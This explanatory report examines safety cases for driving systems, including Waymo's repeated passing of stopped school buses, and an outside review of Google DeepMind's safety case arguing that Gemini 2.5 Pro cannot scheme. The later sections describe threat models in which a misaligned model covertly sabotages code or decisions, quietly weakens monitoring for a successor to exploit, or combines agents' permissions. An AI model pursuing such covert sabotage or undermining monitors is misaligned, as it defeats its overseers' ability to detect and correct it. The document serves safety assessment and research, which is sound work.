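Another approach is to measure danger directly, whatever its cause. The European Commission presented research on such measures to UN vehicle regulators in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues regulatory documents. The researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements could tell crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The time to collision scored 0.832, and chance would score 0.5.

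These measurements don't depend on a list of hazards, so they can reveal a danger that nobody predicted. But they detect a problem only when another road user is close. If the car drove past a STOP board into an empty lane, both measurements would look normal. If one in ten such mistakes involved an oncoming vehicle, the fleet would make an average of ten mistakes for each one detected.

HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) gives two purposes for monitoring vehicles in service, which are to test the safety case's assumptions and to find where remedial action is necessary. But according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, the safety assessment of automated vehicles in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational".

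### Safety cases that change with the data

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes connecting such measurements to the argument. In a repeating cycle, the team identifies the parts of the argument it is least sure of, monitors data about them, analyses whether the data changes its confidence, and responds by changing the system, the argument or the monitoring. Software can do some of this, such as flagging a claim when an indicator crosses its threshold.

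In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe tools that automatically update the safety case after each round of design or testing, other tools that check the result, and a registry that keeps every approved version. They argue that AI systems need this more than aircraft or nuclear plants do. A traditional safety case changes little once engineers have validated the system against fixed requirements, whereas developers often discover what an AI system can do, and how it fails, only after training it.

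For the stop-sign car, such tools would save a lot of work in the last column of the table. They could find every claim that relied on the old model and reject its test scores as evidence for the new one. They would have been less useful before the near miss, because the tools that Lee and colleagues describe take their hazards from a risk assessment, so an up-to-date safety case could still rest on an old list of hazards. A dashboard that updates every night may even make people less likely to question that list. Somebody has to be responsible for adding new branches to the argument as well as updating the numbers in the existing ones.

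### When the detector comes from a supplier

In the example, one company makes both the car and the detector. Many carmakers buy such components from suppliers, who may have to develop them before knowing which car will use them. ISO 26262 calls a component developed this way a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down the safety requirements it expects the component to have to meet and its assumptions about the rest of the car, then develops the component to match. A carmaker that buys the component must then check those assumptions against its own design.

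If the supplier's assumptions about the car don't match the actual car, the standard's guidance calls for an impact analysis, which can lead to three outcomes. The carmaker may show that the difference doesn't affect safety and do nothing. It may change the car or its safety concept. Or the component may have to change, in which case the supplier modifies it or the carmaker chooses a different one.

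Suppose the supplier assumed fixed signs, a top speed of 40 mph and dry roads. An operator that uses the detector in a quarry, with fixed signs and a 20 mph limit, may be able to justify leaving the detector unchanged, even on wet roads. A city taxi company that knows about hand-held boards has to act. It could keep its cars away from roadworks, add a second detector or ask the supplier for a new version.

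The supplier is more candid under this arrangement than in A1.1, because it admits that nobody has yet worked out the right requirements for the component. But the check depends on the quality of the carmaker's own hazard analysis. If neither the supplier nor the carmaker has thought of hand-held boards, both lists will omit them and the check will miss the problem.

When the taxi company reports the boards, the supplier should tell all its other customers, since only they can judge whether the same problem affects them. The supplier also has to tell customers when it replaces the detector, or a carmaker won't know when to rerun the tests in the last column of the table. Lee and colleagues point out that companies increasingly build on models whose makers update them without notice, which undermines the idea of freezing an approved configuration.

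Regulators are now considering whether to approve driving systems separately from vehicles, as they already do for lights and tyres. A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments as benefits. The drawbacks it lists are the difficulty of dividing the requirements, the risk that companies will withhold information from each other, and unclear legal responsibility. It suggests that the system should still be validated in the vehicle, where a mismatch with the supplier's assumptions would be most likely to appear.

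ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI, published in December 2024, adds guidance on the machine learning parts of this process. It sets out a life cycle for data sets, with requirements, verification, safety analysis and maintenance. It also covers measures during operation, so that experience on the road can lead to new data and a retrained model. This would help the detector's developers organise their new images and justify replacing the model. But its AI safety requirements come from the vehicle's safety work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so the decision to slow down to 20 mph near a board would still have to come from that work.

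### What the UN regulation requires

Many countries will soon legally require some of this maintenance for fully driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026, governments voted to add identical rules to two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a country that applies the rules accepts vehicles approved in another. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition, and each country decides how to write the rules into its law.

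The rules were not yet in force in early December 2026. For the 1958 agreement, the text is still a draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, in a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object within six months. It will take effect on the day of adoption, which would be about 30 January 2027. The six-month period rules out a July report by Connected Automated Driving that the regulation would take effect in about a month.

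The regulation contains few tests that a vehicle can simply pass or fail. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that it relies more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring in service, as GlobalAutoRegs records. The main duties are as follows:

- **Safety case.** The manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*). The safety case has to show how the manufacturer identified and controlled the hazards.
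- **Audit.** The manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with periodic internal and external audits, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains from the draft of the 1998 agreement's version. Authorities can also ask for demonstrations and extra tests.
- **Monitoring and reporting.** The manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on trends.
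- **Updating.** The manufacturer has to use what it learns in service to refine its hazards, according to Sidley.

The last duty in the rules comes closest to a direct check on the scoping assumption. A company that found the hand-held boards but did not update its hazard list would struggle to show that it had complied.

It is less certain that the regulator would hear about the boards. SAE, the engineering standards body, proposed in spring 2026 that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one within the declared operating domain (GlobalAutoRegs). That is reasonable, because otherwise manufacturers would have to report every imperfect manoeuvre. But frequency estimates are least reliable for hazards that the monitoring wasn't designed to find. The team in the example had seen only one STOP board in 30,000 miles, and before the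 near miss it would have estimated the frequency from its records as zero.

The guidance that accompanies the rules could have helped earlier. A British proposal for this guidance says that a driving system needs a strategy for responding to instructions from "road safety agents", which may come through lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. The strategy may involve remote staff or letting the agent drive the vehicle. The examples of instructions, such as pulling over or avoiding a particular road, suit police officers better than road workers, but they would still have given an analyst who read them good reason to ask who else gives instructions to drivers.

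The same draft guidance lets assessors consider the scenarios in the safety case when they choose their own tests. An assessor who took every scenario from the manufacturer's document would never test a hand-held board. Assessors can also test at the edge of the operating domain or outside it, so they can try things the manufacturer left out. Consumer Reports wants American regulators to require independent assessment if they adopt a similar framework, so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants manufacturers' reports to regulators to state whether the vehicle was outside its operating domain and to include data such as the miles driven with the system engaged, because crash counts mean little without this information.

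Regulators have not yet decided how updates should work. The topics listed for the next phase of negotiations include system updates, safety cases and monitoring, and the working group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested that regulators could supervise how a company manages its AI, including data, testing and changes, instead of approving each new version of a model again. This would get a repaired stop-sign detector onto the road sooner, but nobody outside the company would have to review the new test results, even though retraining had invalidated the old ones.

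Earlier in October, Japan had raised a harder problem with some new driving systems, which use a single AI model for everything from the camera images to the steering. These systems can respond flexibly to unusual traffic, but the cause of an accident is difficult to find. A team with such a system could still keep its cars away from roadworks and reopen its hazard analysis. But it could not assign the new requirements to a separate detector or decision component, so it would have to argue that the whole model behaves safely and retest all of its behaviour after every retraining.

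## Waymo and stopped school buses: a correction that did not end the problem

American school buses, like hand-held STOP boards, are difficult for a driving system because they tell cars to stop only some of the time. When children get on or off, the bus driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. In Texas, drivers approaching the bus must stop and stay stopped while the signals are on. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly failed to do so in the autumn of 2025, and incidents continued after Waymo repaired its software.

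### From Atlanta to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

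In Austin, Texas, they had. The main dates after that are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its first investigation |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a software fix in all affected cars |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's school district reports 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files recall 25E084 for 3,067 vehicles, which already have the fix |
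| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more incidents occur in Austin |
| 3 March 2026 | The NTSB publishes a preliminary account of the 12 January incident |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

Austin ISD's letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) states that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. The January incidents are much stronger evidence that a problem remained. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's total had reached 24 by the middle of that month.

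The recall query covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query was still open in late November 2026 and could lead to a new or wider recall.

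### A rule about getting out of the way

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the autumn incidents to a software change. The software had long included features to keep cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

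Stopping for school buses and keeping out of their way are both sensible aims. The problem was which one took priority when they conflicted. According to Waymo, the conflict did not cause this behaviour until the predictions changed.

The developers of the prediction software could easily have missed this in a component safety case. Suppose they had to show that the new release predicted other vehicles' movements more accurately than the old one. The release could pass that test and still predict more often that a stopped bus was about to pull away. The developers would have needed a requirement specifically about stopped school buses, and only somebody who had studied how the car used the predictions could have given them one.

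Waymo's fix gave staying stopped for a bus with its signals on priority over clearing the road. The company's monitoring had picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. Waymo does not say whether this was the Atlanta incident, in which NHTSA says the car stopped. In October, engineers traced a rise in such events to the earlier priority on clearing the road. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release.

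But this fault can't explain all the incidents, even in 2025. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. A school district official told CBS News that the company had received 20 citations in Austin alone by 1 December (The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*). At least eight of those citations therefore had another cause, or one that Waymo had not established. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* dates the district's videos from the first week of classes in August, about a month before Waymo's first known case.

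### A wrong answer from a remote agent

The best-documented later incident happened on 12 January, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it step by step. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road had no central divider, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

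Three cars then passed the bus on its side of the road. The Waymo car had meanwhile sent a question to a remote agent, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane beside it. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

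The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated. The agent's answer was wrong, but Waymo's design let one wrong answer send the car past the bus.

The recall's remedy would probably not have helped here. It makes the car stay stopped for a school bus with active signals, but the agent had just told the car that there was no such bus.

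Perception software could have passed a test based on this incident. A sensible requirement would be to recognise active signals or, if unsure, to stop and ask for help, and the car did stop and ask. A component safety case could correctly claim that the software had met this requirement, because the agent was now responsible for deciding whether the signals were active. To show that the car was safe, Waymo would also need evidence about the agent.

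The amount of evidence needed could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the software asks for help at 5% of stopped school buses, and that agents wrongly answer "No" in 2% of those cases. Cars would then pass one in every 1,000 stopped buses, even if the software never makes a mistake. To reduce that to one in 100,000 without asking less often, Waymo would have to cut the agents' error rate to one in 5,000. To show with 95% confidence that it had done so, testers would need about 15,000 realistic trials without a wrong "No".

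The agents would also need requirements for their working conditions, such as how clearly they can see the bus and how long they have to answer. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a still image could make them look off when they are in use. The NTSB does not say whether this agent saw a still image or a video, or whether the stop arms were visible. The prompt's wording also matters because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean either that it was another vehicle or that the bus's signals were off.

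If an agent wrongly says "Yes", the car waits longer than it has to, but a wrong "No" may cause it to drive towards children. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every "No", or keep the car stationary whenever its own cameras still detected a stop arm. If both agents looked at the same poor image, they could make the same mistake, so the second check would help less than multiplying their error rates suggests. Relying on the cameras would sometimes leave a car stuck behind a bus whose arm had jammed.

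In Tempe, Uber had also relied on a person to handle a hazard, but its operator had only seconds to react. Waymo's car had already stopped when it sent its request for help, so there was time for a second check.

### Why incidents continued after the fix

Waymo's engineers had plainly thought of school buses, but one possibility is that they had not considered some of the ways a car can encounter one. In Atlanta, the car came from a side street towards the side of the bus that has no stop arm. The 14 January incident in Austin involved a different make of bus, on a special-needs route. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo later worked with the Austin district to test buses and better understand their lighting patterns. That suggests gaps in what Waymo knew about the signals, although a careful company might run the same tests to rule out a cause.

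The evidence for a wrong requirement is strongest for the autumn fault. Waymo reported that its software had prioritized clearing the road over staying stopped, and that the remedy reversed this order. It is unclear whether the company had written the original order down as a requirement or whether it emerged from how separate features interacted. There is less evidence that a wrong requirement caused the later incidents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo to explain when its software or a remote agent could decide to proceed despite a stopped school bus. If those criteria were too permissive, the car could break the law even if every part of the system followed them.

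The 12 January incident is direct evidence of a poor allocation, but it is only one incident, and the regulators have not said how many of the others involved a remote agent. Better agents and a better prompt might solve much of the problem if most of them did, but Waymo would need a different solution if very few did.

The fix could also have been badly implemented or tested. Waymo's recall report mentions "successful validation" before the roll-out but gives no details of the tests. Waymo's checks on the August release had missed a fault that became apparent only on the road. But later incidents don't prove that the November fix failed at its own task, because it could have stopped cars from driving on to clear the road while other faults continued.

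The most likely explanation is that there were several faults at once. A Waymo car can pass a stopped bus in at least two known ways, through the rule about priority vehicles or through a remote agent, and the eight or more unexplained citations from 2025 may point to others. If there were several faults, Waymo treated the first one its engineers found as though it were most of the problem.

In its letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for information that would settle much of this: the cause of each incident, when each car requested remote help, how Waymo changes the agents' interface, and how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

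### What the counts can show

NHTSA found that most of the incidents came after the fix, but the period after the fix is longer, so the weekly rate may still have fallen. If, for example, there had been 20 incidents in the 12 school weeks before the fix and 25 in the 30 school weeks after, most would have come after it, but the weekly rate would have halved. The regulator has not published the figures needed to check this. Its summary lists eight citations from Austin and treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a blog about AI failures.

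Judging by the school districts' figures, NHTSA seems to know of incidents that the districts have not made public. Of the 24 violations that Austin had counted by mid-January, 14 happened before Waymo's letter of 5 November, so at most 10 came after the fix was complete. Unless NHTSA left out many of Austin's early cases, it must have found a good number of later incidents or incidents in other cities.

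Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim about school bus citations. If the claim is accurate, luck is a poor explanation for the lack of citations, at least in Austin. The district had counted five violations in the eight weeks to mid-January, including the holidays. At that rate, there would have been about 12 more violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and early November. The software or the remote agents may have improved, or Waymo may have changed where and when it drives.

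A violation also has to be detected before it can lead to a citation. UL 4600's principal author, Philip Koopman, points out that Austin has enforcement cameras on its buses, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Waymo's clean record since March is therefore more informative about Austin than about cities without such cameras. Waymo's first known case, on 22 September, did not lead to a citation.

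### Comparison with human drivers

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Koopman reports that the company considers its cars better than human drivers. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district has recorded thousands of violations in a single school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

Those totals don't show who drives better, because they don't account for how often each group meets a school bus. If people committed 3,000 violations, Waymo's 24 would be about 0.8% of the total, so Waymo's cars would be worse than human drivers if they made up less than that share of the traffic that meets Austin's school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they are perhaps ten times worse. He does not show his working in that article, so the figure is best taken as a reason to ask Waymo how many school buses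 its cars encounter.

The average driver may also be the wrong standard. The new UN regulation uses a competent and careful driver as its standard, and such a driver would not pass a stopped school bus. Koopman adds that only about 2% of the people caught by Austin's cameras reoffend. Because all of Waymo's cars run essentially the same software, he treats them as one driver who repeatedly committed the same offence and who, if human, would probably have lost their licence.

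A reader replied to Koopman that self-driving cars may be worth having if they save many lives overall, even if they do worse in some rare situations. That is a reasonable argument against banning the cars, but a weaker one against restricting them near school buses, because Waymo could keep most of the benefit while it repaired the fault. Looking only at the average can also make it easy to miss a risk that falls mainly on children.

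### Waymo's safety case and Koopman's criticism

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's general approach. The safety case's top claim is that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in three layers: the system's architecture, its behaviour on the road, and its operation in service. It also expects to revise the safety case as the software and the evidence change. The rule about priority vehicles seems to belong to the behavioural layer and the remote agent's mistake partly to the operational one, so the approach has a place for both.

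Waymo appears not to have published a safety case for the August release or for the version that replaced it, so outsiders can't tell whether it had written down an assumption that proved false. The recall report does show parts of the paper's method at work, since monitoring detected the first known case and a committee ordered a fix. Waymo was slower to recognise that the fix had not dealt with every cause.

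Koopman's main criticism is that Waymo kept driving while its repairs were unproven. He asks whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had either failed to notice it or failed to act. If it was new, the millions of miles driven by earlier software were poor evidence of how the new software would behave around school buses. Waymo's recall report supports the second possibility for the fault it describes. It dates the behaviour to the August release, and the company had passed 100 million miles the month before.

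He also suspects that unusual rules, such as those for a stop sign on a bus, are hard for a system built as a single end-to-end learned model, though he stresses that he doesn't know the cause. The recall report gives some reason for caution here, since engineers traced the autumn fault to a change in prediction and its effect on one rule.

By June 2026, Koopman had counted three problems that caused further incidents after Waymo announced a quick fix: school buses, flooded roads and motorway construction zones (*A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*). After six construction-zone events in April, Waymo restricted motorway driving. It then relied on measures such as keeping its cars out of mapped construction zones, but seven more events followed on 18 May, and Waymo stopped all motorway driving the next day.

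Austin's school district wanted a restriction that was simpler to enforce. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have suspended service for about eight hours a day, including both rush hours, but it depended only on the time of day and did not require cars to recognise a bus. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Waymo refused. The 12 January incident happened at 7:55 a.m., within the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid.

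## An AI laboratory's safety case examined by outside reviewers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published a safety case that outsiders can examine, which Waymo has not done for its school-bus software. The safety case appeared in May 2025 and covers the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026, outside reviewers reported that it had important gaps if used to justify deploying the model. Most of the gaps were in the earlier analysis.

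The case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Evans, Kokotajlo, Bushnaq and their co-authors (2024) had sketched three ways to argue that scheming would not lead to catastrophe, one of which was to argue that the system is incapable of scheming. Google DeepMind made a similar argument in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues, so it did not have to prove that the model's goals were the right ones, which is harder.

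The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how its developers monitor it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Test results support the second part. The first part depends on the earlier analysis, in which Google DeepMind described three threat models: sabotage of code, of research and of people's decisions. The case doesn't follow AMLAS and has no assumption labelled A1.1, but its first part similarly turns a concern about harm into something that testers can measure on a model. If the first part is wrong, a model can lack stealth and still be dangerous.

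### The reviewers and their standard

The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). Some had never worked on a safety case, but Robin Bloomfield had co-written Adelard's argument templates and helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the team applied.

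Assurance 2.0 requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter authors' tendency to look for evidence that they are right. They also judged the case as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, a stricter test than a research paper normally faces.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise they worked from published documents, so some of the analyses they found missing may exist inside the company.

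### Which system, and used by whom

The top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the diagram of the argument, the model and its deployment appear only as "AI model X" and "deployment Y". Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether these labels covered only the language model or also the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They wrote their own description of a realistic internal deployment, with eleven components, including the memory, the logs and the people who approve the model's work. According to them, Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

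The other ten components matter because they can supply what the model lacks. If an engineer pastes the monitoring team's documentation into the model's instructions, the model doesn't need to work out how the company monitors it. Software that splits a task into many small steps can also hide a harmful sequence, because each step looks harmless. The reviewers therefore objected to the argument's wording that the model lacks "at least one" of the two capabilities, and recommended that Google DeepMind show that it lacks both.

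Google DeepMind's safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean deployment in one laboratory or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The scope affects how much evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues assessed the deployment by the three factors that car engineers use, and judged the severity high, the exposure possibly high and the controllability uncertain. On the car industry's scale, the worst class for all three gives integrity level D. If a narrow deployment reduced exposure from E4, the highest class, to E2, the level would fall to B. That scale was designed for driving, so this is only an analogy, but readers can't make even this rough estimate without knowing the scope of the deployment.

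### Three threat models and no hazard log

Google DeepMind described its threat models in ordinary prose instead of a hazard log. It gave no severity ratings or likelihood estimates and did not define "severe harm". In a related paper, its researchers left the exact threshold for society to decide. That is defensible, but an assessor still needs a figure. Barrett and colleagues set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

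Without a hazard log, nobody can trace a test back to the hazard it is meant to control. Suppose the log had an entry for the model removing a type of event from the security logs, which the company could tolerate at most once in ten years. Engineers could then work out how often a human reviewer could miss such a change without exceeding that limit, and testers would have a pass mark. Google DeepMind had no such target and described some of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". SMIRK's developers had the same problem and took their 93% from an example in a manual.

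### Harm by other routes

The most serious gap is that Google DeepMind did not argue that its three threat models were complete. The first part of its argument concerns every route by which a misaligned model could cause severe harm, so one credible route that needs little stealth or awareness would refute it.

Barrett and colleagues brainstormed possible routes and worked out four kinds in detail. In one example, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of an important system. The agent submits a change with a plausible summary, it passes the automatic tests, and a colleague approves it. When traffic rises, the new settings set off a chain of failures in Google Cloud that disrupts airlines and payment companies. This could happen even if the agent had no hidden goal and concealed nothing.

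A misaligned model could also slightly weaken some monitoring software, causing no harm until a more capable successor exploits the weakness. A safety case that covers one model at a time could easily miss this.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had inferred from this premise that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers gave two main counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

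Knight Capital is a poor example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's losses were well above it. Both incidents were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur who got an update like CrowdStrike's approved might not have to hide much, so the case is a fair objection to requiring "top human-level" stealth. It is not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have carried out such sabotage, and the reviewers did not try to show that severe harm would occur.

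Google DeepMind could answer many of these objections by narrowing its claim to harm through scheming, the subject of most of its paper. Scheming involves concealment by definition, so accidents would no longer count against the claim. The reviewers suggest either narrowing the claim in this way or adding arguments for the other routes to harm. A narrower claim would be easier to defend, but the wider safety case would then need to address accidents separately.

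The reviewers found no sign that Google DeepMind had used a recognised method of hazard analysis. Such a method leaves a record of where the analysts looked, though it can't guarantee a complete list of hazards. With STPA, for example, analysts would treat the engineer who grants permissions as a controller and ask what happens if the engineer grants too many, which would lead them directly to the coding agent. Without a record, outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind considered the hazard of excessive permissions and dismissed it, or never thought of it.

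The reviewers brainstormed their own list of routes and roughly judged how plausible each one is. That is good enough to find a missing route, but it would not support a claim that their list was complete either.

### What the laboratory set out to do

Google DeepMind may never have intended its paper to meet this standard. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. Google DeepMind cited the case in the public model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests it had some practical role. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and "intended for illustration only". If the case was research, many of its gaps are unfinished work rather than mistakes.

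The reviewers praise Google DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and call the argument unusually explicit for an AI company. The laboratory had already listed several of their objections, including that AI agents can act faster than their supervisors and that commercial pressure may weaken oversight. The reviewers conclude that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals with some of the same issues, but it came out on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review, so it is not a response. Google now defines internal deployment as release to Google employees, and has a separate category for high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. It says it tries to test models with suitable tools and software around them. It draws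 on internal taxonomies, its own experts and outside research to identify risks, but does not name a method of hazard analysis.

The new framework also turns the argument from inability into a general rule. Google analyses the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities they require. If a model reaches none of the resulting thresholds, Google deems its risk acceptable. Google requires a safety case only for models that reach a critical level. For all other models, the decision depends heavily on the list of foreseeable paths, and the framework does not require anyone to argue that the list is complete.

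Google's later work covers more of this subject. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) describes a structured taxonomy of threats from the laboratory's own agents. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) tested whether models would scheme if given the opportunity during real internal use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on the assessment's scope and key assumptions, and on threat models for loss of control.

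### Hazards without a fixed use

The stop-sign detector performs one task, so its analysts could at least describe the roads and signs it would encounter. Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one that developers create without explicitly considering the final system it will be part of. The same model may draft an email and later change a data centre's access rules. An agent that has 20 tools and takes five steps can use them in 3.2 million different sequences, even without counting differences in which files it changes. Nobody can examine each sequence individually, and the next version of the software may add another tool.

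Google DeepMind's approach is a sensible response to this difficulty. If every dangerous use requires a certain capability, testers can look for that capability instead of listing the uses, and one set of results could cover millions of tasks. But somebody still has to show that every dangerous use requires it, and the coding agent is a reason to doubt that.

Hazard analysis is also more manageable inside a company than for a public product. Google decides which teams may use a model and what tools and permissions they get. It can't foresee every task, but it could list those teams and begin with the ones whose work affects security or the training of later models.

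### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues propose to start from the system and its use. They call work on dangerous capabilities "significant and essential", but object that it usually considers a model apart from any particular deployment. Their alternative is the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), which links four smaller arguments:

- an ethical argument, which weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness;
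- an argument for the safety of the whole system, based on SACE;
- an argument for any model trained for a specific purpose, based on AMLAS;
- an argument for any general-purpose model, based on capability tests, audits and attempts to make it misbehave.

Suppose a coding agent maintains a company's logging software. The system analysts would identify the hazard that the agent stops recording a type of security event. They might block the agent from changing certain rules and require a person to approve all other changes. Tests of the model's stealth would then support the specific claim that this person would notice a deliberate omission. If the agent's output rose from 30 changes a day to 300, the claim might fail even if the model had not changed. The team might also want to record everything that engineers type to the agent, and the ethical argument would have to justify the loss of privacy.

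This approach would deal with the missing system definition and give the team a reason to keep a hazard log. The list of hazards might still be incomplete, because the approach relies on SACE, which only partly addresses that problem.

Analyzing each use separately could also miss hazards that arise from the uses in combination. Barrett and colleagues point out that many copies of a model, each with limited permissions, might together have nearly as much access as a network administrator. Fifty teams could each write a sound safety case for their own agent without mentioning this hazard, so the company would also need to analyze all its agents together.

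### When the case should cease to hold

Google DeepMind expected its safety case to cover "immediate successors" of the model released within four months. Barrett and colleagues consider this too informal because it isn't tied to anything measurable. They also note that developers are working to improve the capabilities that the model lacks according to the case. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and the planning skills that customers want would also help a model to act stealthily. The stop-sign team came across hand-held boards by chance, but an AI company's ordinary work is likely to give models these capabilities sooner or later, which would make the claim false.

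The reviewers want developers to state three things in advance:

- **Boundaries:** the model version, deployment and level of capability beyond which the case no longer holds.
- **Triggers for reassessment:** events such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats.
- **Monitoring:** how the company will collect near misses, strange behaviour and changes in test results, and use them to update the hazard log.

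A developer might state, for example, that a case holds for one version of a model, used by three named teams without internet access. If a fourth team adopted the model, the case would not cover that team until somebody extended the analysis. A four-month limit on the case would not catch this change if it happened in the second week.

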